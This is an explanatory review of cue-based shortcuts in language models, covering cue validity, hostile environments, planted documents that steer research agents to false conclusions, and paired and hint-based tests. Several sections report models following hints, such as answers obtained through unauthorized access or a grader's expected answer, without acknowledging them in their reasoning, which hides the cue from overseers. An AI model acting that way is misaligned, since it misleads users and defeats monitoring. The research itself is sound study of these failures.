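# When cue-based shortcuts in language models are reliable and when adversarial users exploit them

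## What is a cue-based shortcut, and when is an environment benign or hostile to it?

A cue-based shortcut is a way of answering a question from one or a few surface features of the input, without the reasoning the task calls for. Psychologists have studied such shortcuts in people since the 1970s, mostly under the name "heuristics". Machine-learning researchers have since found them in image classifiers and language models. A shortcut takes little effort and is often right. How often it is right depends on the inputs and on whether anyone gains by making them misleading.

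### Cues, cue validity and shortcuts

Suppose a user asks a language model whether a certain supplement prevents migraine. The model finds a web page with a university crest, an abstract and numbered references, and it repeats the page's conclusion without looking for the trial behind it. The crest and layout are cues, meaning features of the input that correlate with the right answer and that a reader can notice without working through the problem. Official-looking pages are probably more accurate than anonymous ones on average, so the cue carries some information, but it isn't what makes the conclusion true.

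Cue validity expresses how good a cue is. It is the share of right answers among the cases in which the cue points to any answer at all:

validity = right / (right + wrong)

Suppose a model faces 100 cases in which it must choose between two pages that contradict each other. In 40 of them, both pages look equally official, so the cue doesn't favor either one. In the other 60, the more official-looking page is right 48 times, which gives the cue a validity of 48/60, or 0.8. The discrimination rate is how often the cue distinguishes between the options, here 60 times in 100. Accuracy depends on both validity and discrimination rate. A model that follows the cue where it can and guesses in the other cases would get about 68 of the 100 right. The validity of 0.8 holds only for the cases that were counted. For a model in use, the relevant cases come from its deployment environment, which is all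 the inputs it receives in that use, including the people and documents that produce them.

Official-looking pages have also misled agents in an experiment. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents supporting false conclusions and placed them among the sources available to research agents, which search in many steps and then write a report. Without the planted documents, no report contained the false conclusion. With them, the agents adopted it in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like scientific papers and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. The rate was 61.0% when the documents were attributed to a high-authority institution and 46.2% when they were attributed to a low-authority one. The comparison of institutions is perhaps cleaner, since a document in the style of a paper may also present more apparent evidence than a post.

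This is a shortcut, and not simply ignorance, because the models running the agents could check the documents but often did not during a long research task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, asked to check each one with a search engine, had all identified as misleading. Three of those five models then ran the agents.

Such a cue can still be a good one. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed vision-language models, which read images as well as text, screenshots of identical news articles under the mastheads of eight outlets and asked whether this was a credible news source. In the model they studied most closely, the score for "yes" over "no" ranged from +6.3 for *The New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. The ranking correlated at 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, although a correlation from only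 eight outlets is very uncertain. The model made local errors, such as ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* when the raters did the opposite. When Liao and Cao also varied the quality of the article's evidence, the masthead weighed about 1.8 times as much as the content. Some of that emphasis on the masthead is reasonable because the question was about the source, but it is less suitable for a reader who wants to know whether the article itself is sound.

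### How training produces shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to improve its predictions on the training data. Nothing in that procedure distinguishes a feature that is the reason for the answer from one that merely accompanies it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the now standard example of an image classifier that recognises cows well but fails when the cow is on a beach. Most cows in its training pictures stood on grass, so grass predicted the label "cow".

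Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Three rules fit these pictures equally well: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Nothing in the pictures favored shape, the rule people expect. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data and fail on data that differ systematically from it.

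The same thing happens with text. In an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. A model trained on about 4,000 of them learned to predict a positive verdict from the mention alone. Models also pick up cues from ordinary, unfiltered text. In *Do You Trust Me?* (2026), Yeo, Churina and Jaidka found that texts people trust and texts they distrust produce systematically different activity inside language models. They trace the difference to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text without being taught what trustworthy writing looks like. More data does not reliably fix the problem. According to *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), chance associations in training text lead to confident errors that persist as models grow.

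In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved for a small case that a network can learn a shortcut and fail to learn the real rule, even when the data contain both. Each input is a row of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they agree, so neither value alone helps predict it. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the right answer in all but a share λ of the inputs, where it is the opposite. A two-layer network learns the third value first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most inputs correctly by a wide margin, which leaves little error to learn from and keeps the real rule suppressed. If λ shrinks fast enough as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where the shortcut matches the right answer and to 0 on those where it does not. This happens even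 with roughly as many examples as would be enough to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

The proof applies to a toy network and a nearly perfect cue. For a cue that is wrong at a constant rate, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but also retains the shortcut.

### The two ways an environment turns hostile

How well a learned shortcut works therefore depends on how closely the training data matches what comes later. The psychologist Keith Stanovich defines a good match in "Perceiving rationality correctly", his commentary in the debate that Chater, Felin and colleagues (2017) published as *Mind, rationality, and cognition*. He writes about people, and distinguishes fast, automatic Type 1 processing from the slower Type 2 reasoning that can override it. An environment is benign for Type 1 processing if it contains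 useful cues that the person has absorbed through practice and has no "other individuals who will adjust their behavior" to exploit those who rely on such cues alone.

Either condition can fail without the other, and so an environment can turn hostile in two ways.

An environment can be hostile because its cues are poor. When no available cue is usable, the mind still makes a judgment, but it substitutes an attribute only weakly related to the one it is trying to judge. A research agent faces this problem in a field where sound and unsound studies look alike. Even if every author is honest, a paper's appearance is weak evidence of whether its result is sound.

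An environment can also be hostile because other people notice which simple cues trigger an automatic response and arrange those cues to their own advantage. Stanovich mentions advertisements and supermarket floors laid out to maximise revenue. Website owners do the same to language models when they add a crest and a reference list because models repeat content from pages that have them.

Poor cues and manipulated cues both lead the model to wrong answers, and a single wrong answer often doesn't show which is the cause. If cues are merely poor, their validity doesn't depend on whether anyone relies on them. A sample of recent inputs will show the problem, and a better cue may solve it. Manipulators target a cue because the model relies on it, so the cue's validity before the model came into use is a weak guide to its validity afterwards, and a replacement cue gives the same people a new target.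 Averages can also hide manipulation. A crest might be a reliable cue on 99 pages in 100, while the hundredth is a forgery on exactly the question where the forger stands to gain. By Stanovich's wording, an environment whose cues are valid today is still not benign if it contains somebody who will exploit them.

Writers on the subject do not always separate environments that mislead by accident from those in which someone misleads on purpose. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, call a medical environment "safe" for diagnostic heuristics if it has stable statistical regularities, little noise or distortion, and few atypical cases. Their unsafe environments include faulty laboratory equipment and the first months of COVID-19, when doctors mistook the new disease for influenza. They also include patients who conceal information and the healthy volunteers who feigned symptoms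 to enter psychiatric hospitals in David Rosenhan's study. A single category may be enough for judging whether a diagnosis made in these environments is reliable. It is too coarse for predicting what happens after doctors change their method, because a determined impostor might respond to the change, while a virus that resembles influenza will not.

### Do shortcuts do more good than harm?

Critics of research on cognitive bias have long complained that it focuses too much on errors and neglects the many judgements that heuristics get right. Stanovich answers that nobody can tell whether it emphasises errors too much or too little. Knowing this would require the exact distribution of benign and hostile environments a person faces, and the harms and benefits of relying on automatic processing in each.

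Let *h* be the share of hostile cases, *g* the gain from using the shortcut in a benign case, and *c* the loss in a hostile one. The shortcut helps on balance only if (1 − *h*)*g* is greater than *hc*, that is, if *h* is below *g*/(*g* + *c*). If trusting an official-looking page saves one minute of checking, and trusting a false one leads to two hours of repair, the shortcut helps on balance only if fewer than one page in 121 is hostile. If the repair took only one minute, the threshold would be one half.

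The ecological school around Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd judges a shortcut by the environment in which it is used. Samuel Nordli, Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer describe good decisions as a fit between a mental mechanism and the structure of information in the world, which they compare to Herbert Simon's pair of scissors, whose blades work only together. For example, the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* cannot measure a nest site directly, so it lays a scent trail of fixed length, walks the site again, and judges the area by how often it crosses its own trail. Whether this is a good rule depends on the nest sites where the ant uses it. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, summarises the ecological position as the view that heuristics are not inherently flawed and that biases appear when heuristics operate outside the domain they suit.

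The two camps disagree less about Stanovich's first condition than the tone of their exchanges suggests, and Stanovich himself insists that automatic processing serves people well most of the time. The ecological literature usually describes an environment by listing its cues and their values, validities, overlap and discrimination rates. Stanovich's second condition adds what these statistics leave out, which is whether other people read them and rearrange the cues. He thinks such people are common because market economies reward them, and that the modern world is becoming more hostile to anyone who relies on automatic responses alone.

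In *Hostile Epistemology*, a 2022 philosophical address, Nguyen argues that limited reasoners cannot give up shortcuts. The world contains far more than anyone can investigate, and a non-expert who needs an expert is by definition unable to check the expert's knowledge. People therefore look for signs of official standing, such as a medical degree or a post at a university they have heard of, but these are easy to fake well enough to fool a non-expert. Checking the institution instead of the person raises the same problem, because the non-expert must then judge the institution. Nguyen expects no final remedy. For example, he now chooses drinks with ugly labels, on the theory that marketing people make handsome labels and mediocre spirits, but he notes that if enough buyers did the same, marketers would switch to plain labels.

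Hostility in Nguyen's sense does not require malice. A food company that tries out recipes and keeps whatever sells may end up exploiting the human taste for sugar and salt without meaning to. This case still belongs with manipulation, because the cue changes in ways that benefit someone. His other example, the planet Mars, is hostile only because humans are not suited to it, and corresponds to the case of poor cues.

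It is less clear how far the argument applies to language models. The models that ran Zhu and colleagues' agents could identify the false documents, so limited capacity alone does not explain why they adopted the conclusions. A model's limits also depend partly on the budget its operator sets. Nguyen is probably still right that some shortcuts must remain, since no agent can verify every page and each verification relies on further pages, but this does not make any particular shortcut unavoidable.

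### Why "benign" is relative to a model and a task

In their reply to commentators, Teppo Felin, Jan Koenderink and Joachim Krueger object to treating cues as ready-made features of the environment, as the discussion so far has done. Any scene contains an indefinite number of features, and none is marked as relevant. Many species of frog will not recognise a fly directly in front of them unless it moves. After a murder in a lecture hall, a cigar butt by the back door could be decisive evidence or litter, depending on what the detective is looking for. The three argue that saying an organism searches through cues in order of validity does not explain what a cue is or why the organism notices one cue rather than another. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* (Felin and Koenderink, 2022) develops the objection further, but presents it as a limit on the ecological approach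 rather than a wholesale rejection.

Nordli, Todd and Gigerenzer can accept much of this objection. They already hold that perception is specific to the perceiver, and that whether a person can use recognition as a cue depends on what that person has encountered before. The objection applies more strongly to descriptions that call an environment benign without saying for whom. Stanovich's own definition avoids this problem because it requires cues that the reasoner has learned.

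In language models, the dependence on the reasoner can be measured. Liao and Cao tested seven models and found that they differed in which source cues could override an article's content. Changing the masthead moved credibility scores by 2.3 points in one model and 10.9 in another of about the same size, so a forged masthead would be much less effective against the first. Page layout and a named author did not override the content in these tests, but the research agents of Zhu and colleagues were quite sensitive to whether a document had the form of a paper.

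The strength of a cue also depends on the task. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve language models items with equivalent content under different source names and asked which was better. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine, and 19% when they were about computer vision. This is sensible, since the journal's name is a weaker cue in computer vision than in medicine. Models can also fail to use a cue that is present. One small model preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on the social network X, @apfactcheck, although an informed person would recognise the same organisation. Khan and colleagues point out that such gaps leave room for deceptive identities.

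An environment is benign only relative to a particular model and task. When an operator switches models, a benign environment may become hostile even though no web page has changed, because the new model responds to a cue that the old one ignored and that someone was already faking.

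## How can one tell that a model answered from a cue?

Whether an environment is benign for a model depends on which cues the model follows, and an ordinary test score doesn't show which ones those are. A right answer can come from working through the problem, from a cue that happened to suggest the correct answer, or from a habit of giving the cautious answer. When the test resembles the training data, all three can produce nearly the same score.

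*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a character in a story believes. Training on a dataset prone to shortcuts raised a small model's accuracy on that dataset from 49.5% to over 93%, but the model's accuracy on another theory-of-mind test fell from 38.5% to below 33%.

To expose a shortcut, a tester needs conflict items, inputs where the cue points to one answer and the facts point to another. For language models, the method goes back to HANS, a 2019 test of sentence inference by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen. Its pairs include "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it.

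### Paired questions and the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 m away. Most chat models recommended walking. This is a conflict item, since the short distance suggests walking but an unstated constraint, that the car has to be there, requires driving. A model that answers "drive" has not necessarily noticed the constraint, because it might give the same answer to every walk-or-drive question.

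Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate these two possibilities by asking each question in two versions. In one of their pairs, the first version is about a person who needs to get a car washed before a road trip, with the car wash five minutes away. The right answer is to drive. In the second version the person only needs to pick up a gift card from the car wash counter, so the right answer is to walk. A model that registers the constraint should change its answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the size of this change selectivity:

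S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model picks the constrained action (driving) when the constraint applies, and p(R) is how often it picks the same action when the constraint is removed. Suppose a model recommends driving in 10 of 10 trials for the wash and in 9 of 10 for the gift card. It would score perfectly on the wash question alone, but its selectivity is only 0.1. A model that always recommends driving has a selectivity of 0, as does one that always recommends walking.

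Comparing the two versions also shows how far a test with only constrained questions can mislead. Average accuracy over both versions is (p(A) + 1 − p(R))/2. Accuracy on the constrained version alone exceeds this by half the difference between p(R), the rate at which the model applies absent constraints, and 1 − p(A), the rate at which it misses real ones. A test with only constrained questions therefore overstates accuracy whenever the first rate is higher than the second.

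#### Varying the distance

Seven of the models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so Li, Zhang and colleagues could compute the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". They varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 m to 100 km, and did the same for a coffee shop, where the customer doesn't need a car. Their score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to that of "drive", so it is positive when the model favors walking. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its car-wash score would be negative and the same at every distance.

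In all seven models, the car-wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee-shop curve did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The constraint lowered each model's curve by a roughly constant amount, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models. Qwen3-32B, for example, first favored driving at 5 km for coffee and at 2 km for the car wash. With the car wash 10 m away, its score was 4.9, meaning "walk" was more than 100 times as probable as "drive".

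Six of the seven models favored walking to a car wash 100 m away. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving in all six phrasings of the question, so anyone using an ordinary test would have concluded that it understood the constraint. But its curve across distances had the same shape as the other models' curves. Its preference for walking was weak, only 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 m away, so a shift of about 2.5 was enough to make it favor driving to the car wash at every distance.

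A shifted curve does not necessarily cause errors. When Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the price of a shop that could not provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price, although their curves still resembled those without the constraint. Such a model is reliable over the range tested, but a stronger cue might still change its choice.

#### From 500 prompts to 100 validated pairs

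To find out how common the problem is, Li, Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 500 prompts with various cues and constraints. On the 142 basic questions where a constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. Accuracy was only 61.5% on presence constraints, where an object has to be at the destination, as with the car wash, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% on the other kinds, such as a closed shop or a load too heavy to carry. In 19 scenarios written with three levels of cue strength, accuracy fell from 84.3% with a weak cue to 70.0% with a strong one.

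These prompts are less suitable for measuring selectivity, because the versions with and without a constraint differed in length by about ten words on average, and other differences in wording could have changed the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs with minimal edits, such as replacing "couch" with "lamp" to remove the problem of weight. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Ten models then answered each version seven times. The table shows the results for four of them.

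| | Chose the constrained action when the constraint applied | Chose it when the constraint was removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The ten models applied absent constraints at rates of 12% to 39%, compared with 10% for the human raters. Every model made this error more often than it missed a real constraint, so ordinary accuracy overstated the performance of all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the constrained questions but fourth on the pairs. The raters' 10% is somewhat too low, because the same ratings determined which pairs stayed in the test.

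The models again missed constraints mostly in the presence questions. GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action in 47% of those trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in all of them. These are model versions from July 2026, and the trials forced a choice between two options, which is narrower than the advice a user would normally get.

Pairs are just as important for judging a remedy. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised the share of the 500 prompts it got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on the validated pairs, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because the model applied more constraints that weren't there. Automated graders can make this error too. One grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers to constraint-free questions as wrong when its instructions named the constraint. It made no errors when its instructions gave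 only the question, the right answer and the response.

### What answers leave open about internal computation

Li, Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to behavior. High selectivity rules out a fixed default, but a model could achieve it with a second shortcut, such as associating the word "couch" with vehicles without taking into account what a person can carry. More varied pairs make this less likely but don't rule it out. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model failed to register the constraint. The shift in the distance curves suggests that the constraint had an effect but the short distance outweighed it.

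Researchers can also look inside a model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some internal features worked like a lookup table, for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while others calculated. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying digits and left out the lookup.

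Such tracing does not always succeed. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that changed factual answers after a hint attributed to an authority. The change was easy to detect from outside the model, even with a rule based only on the final answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to find a compact mechanism behind it. The computation may be spread over many parts of the network, or the analyses may have missed a compact mechanism.

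### Inserting a hint and reading the reasoning

In a second method, the tester asks a question alone, then asks it again with an added cue, such as a professor's opinion, that favors a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch. The tester then reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to see whether the cue appears there as a reason.

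A switch to the hinted answer is stronger evidence that the model used the hint in some experimental designs than in others. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints and only questions the model answered correctly without them, so the model's original errors can't explain a switch. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the method to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the wrong option that a written hint suggested. According to an AI judge, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. The rate also depended on the kind of hint:

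- **The model's own supposed earlier answer:** 35.5%
- **The opinion of a Stanford professor:** 53.9%
- **An answer key in the question's metadata:** 69.9%
- **The answer expected by an automated grader:** 77.7%
- **An answer obtained through unauthorized access:** 79.4%

People who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

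These rates are much higher than those in the best-known earlier study, published by Anthropic in 2025, which found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For more worrying hints, such as those involving unauthorized access, Anthropic reported 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model.

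The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured rate of acknowledgment. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases with three classifiers and obtained three different rates. For the professor hint, Young's main judge found acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases, while a procedure that began with keyword matching found it in 97.3%, probably because the keyword step accepts any mention of the professor and the judge counts only reasoning that depends on the professor's opinion. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the judge's criterion.

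Young placed the hints in the prompt, but an agent also encounters many cues in web pages and other tool results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested cues about user preferences in 15 open-weight models. All 15 were less likely to say they were following a cue when it came from a tool than when it came from the user. They were also less likely to say so when they had to infer the cue. The experiment does not identify the cause, but it suggests that reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to tell whether it followed a cue that a website owner controls.

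#### Does silence about a hint mean the reasoning is false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that written reasoning necessarily compresses what the network did, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small Llama and Gemma models and later extended the work to reasoning models. In the small models, chains of thought that never mentioned a hint could still carry part of its influence on the answer. Sampling more answers also made it more likely that at least one chain would mention the professor hint. With 16 samples, that chance came close to 90% in one model but stayed below 50% in the other two. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers.

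The distinction between incomplete and false reasoning is sound, but the sampling result supports it less than it seems to. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one in 16 would do so about 89% of the time, but a user normally sees only one chain. Anthropic also found that chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The change in the answer is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the omission of the cue from the reasoning. The omission mainly shows that an overseer would not have discovered the cue by reading the reasoning.

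#### Measuring influence when the answer stays the same

Counting switched answers misses hints that influence a model without changing its answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) instead asked three small reasoning models each question 200 to 500 times with and without a hint, and compared the probabilities. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant factor, at least when the answer's probability without the hint was between 10% and 90%. With a factor of 2.7, for example, a probability of 10% would rise to 23% and one of 50% to 73%. The same influence can thus flip a close decision and leave a confident one unchanged, so the number of flips depends partly on how hard the questions are. In the car-wash curves, the constraint similarly added a roughly constant amount to the score.

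Guo and colleagues attributed the hints to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. Hints from the professor had the largest effect, and those from the dog had about as much effect as those from the friend. The dog is the better test of shortcut use, because a careful reasoner might give weight to a professor's opinion as evidence about the right answer. Two of the models also moved toward the suggested answer when the prompt said the source of the hint was never right.

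### Changing the written steps

Another test changes the model's written reasoning but not the question. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic with one written intermediate step. For 2 × 9 − 19, the model writes 18 − 19 and then the result modulo 97. Wang and colleagues replaced the intermediate number with a random one. The final answer should change if the model follows its written step, and stay the same if it computes the result directly from the question.

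Models learned to follow the step when few of the steps in their training data contained errors. Above a critical error rate, they still wrote the step but ignored it when giving the answer. Longer training could also make a model rely less on the step.

Wang and colleagues then made shortcuts possible with problems such as (a − b) × c, taking remainders after division by 38. Some values of c narrow down the answer or give it away. For example, if c is 0, the result is 0 whatever a and b are. The researchers conclude that the model skipped its written step more often on these problems. That is plausible, but the test probably exaggerates the effect. When c is 0, changing the intermediate number can't change the product, so even a model that followed every step would give the same final answer. The evidence that errors in the training data cause skipping doesn't have this weakness, because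 it comes from problems where a different intermediate number always gives a different result.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

Paired questions and hints both require the tester to think of the cue in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate that step for text classifiers and then check whether the classifier uses what the search finds. The procedure has four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for example whether the second sentence contains a negation.
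2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. The program looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, which makes them conflict items. It drops the pattern unless the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the program counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

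The fourth stage is necessary because a correlation in the data doesn't show that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search produced ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. The causal check confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio with the associated label was about 10. Correcting for the confirmed patterns during training raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 percentage points, which suggests that these shortcuts caused some of its errors.

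On film reviews, the search found patterns that predicted the label well, but the check confirmed none of the 13 it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because a sentiment classifier should rely partly on words of praise.

In an audit, 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label, but an edit that removes one pattern may also change something else. Because the program often removes several patterns together, the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. The search finds only patterns that code can express as a yes-or-no test, such as whether a web page has a numbered reference list. It probably could not detect a generally scholarly tone.

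## On which inputs do shortcuts give right answers?

A model that follows a cue gives accurate answers when the cue is valid, appears often enough to decide most cases, and has the same association with the answer in use as in the training data. Conflict items, where the cue points to a wrong answer, must also be rare, since each one lowers the cue's validity.

### How accuracy depends on the mix of inputs

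Suppose a company uses a model to send each support request to either the billing team or the technical team. Words like "invoice" point to billing, and words like "crash" point to the technical team. When a request contains neither kind of word, the model guesses and is right half the time. "The invoice page won't load" is a conflict item, because "invoice" points to billing but the customer needs a technician. The counts in this table are invented, and each row describes 1,000 requests.

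| | Cue agrees with the facts | Conflict items | No cue | Cue validity | Accuracy of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 900 | 20 | 80 | 0.98 | 94% |
| Month when the invoice page breaks | 700 | 220 | 80 | 0.76 | 74% |
| Customers who write very short requests | 450 | 10 | 540 | 0.98 | 72% |
| Test made only of conflict items | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The model is the same in every row. When the invoice page breaks, 200 more customers who need a technician mention invoices, and accuracy falls by 20 points even though nobody meant to mislead the model. When requests are very short, the cue is as valid as before, but more than half of them lack it, so accuracy falls by about the same amount.

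Some evidence suggests that everyday problems often resemble the first row. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate about 10,000 classification problems, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. Only a few features in each problem had much effect on the answer, as in the real datasets used for comparison. A network trained on such problems also predicted people's choices better than several established psychological models did. This fits the ecological view that simple strategies suit everyday problems, although the problems came from a language model rather than from everyday life. Operators can't infer from these results whether the cues in a particular deployment are good.

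### Common tasks and probable answers

Language models first learn by predicting the next word of Internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this training should affect everything the models do later. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the task, the answer or the input is common, even on tasks with a fixed answer, where probability should make no difference.

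"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the answer did.

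GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places appear in Internet text over 100 times as often as ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when it was 12, it produced a different fluent sentence about being unprepared for the apocalypse. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

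The apocalypse sentence suggests that the cue was fluent English. Fluency is normally a good sign that someone has decoded a message correctly, since most messages are ordinary sentences. It doesn't help when the message is a scrambled list of words, or when many fluent sentences would fit the model's rough idea of the text.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It seemed to do about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, forming acronyms correctly 99.9% of the time from the second letters of words and 100% from the first letters. But a gap reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, when all the words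 in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. Even on the acronyms, it used far more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for the rare version, so tasks with similar accuracy can still differ in difficulty.

Newer models are much better at simple text tasks, at least when they reason. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of trials without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. On one item, GPT-5.4 improved from 0 correct answers in 100 trials to 100.

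Larger models may also give right answers on inputs that are too unusual for smaller ones. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted examples of unusual tasks into training text at controlled frequencies, then trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not.

#### Familiar names and ordinary outcomes

Familiarity can also be a cue to whether a model can answer a question correctly. In a 2025 study on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. Features that lead to a "can't answer" response are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This works for Michael Jordan, whose sport the model gives correctly, and for the unknown Michael Batkin, about whom it declined to answer. It failed when the researchers asked for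 a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, and the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. A familiar name is probably a good cue that the model can give the facts people ask about most, but a poorer cue that it can give other details about the same person.

A similar pattern appears in everyday reasoning, in people as well as language models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes to complete. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, and nearly everyone gets this right. If the soup is on the table instead, the better answer is "colder", and both people and models often miss it. People were right 92% of the time when the usual change of state followed and 79% when a small edit prevented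 it. Some models now follow the usual pattern less than people do, and their overall accuracy was higher, at 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2, compared with 71% for people.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

A model that follows one cue fails whenever that cue misleads it, but it can be right far more often if it uses many cues that each cover a small part of the cases. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found this kind of arrangement in how four language models, including Llama3-8B, did arithmetic.

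A language model can compute 226 − 68 by combining simple rules, none of which gives the answer alone. One neuron, a single unit in the network, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the score of every number in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get both increases, and further neurons could make 158 the highest-scoring of the three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers, and 91% of these neurons matched a simple pattern that the researchers could describe.

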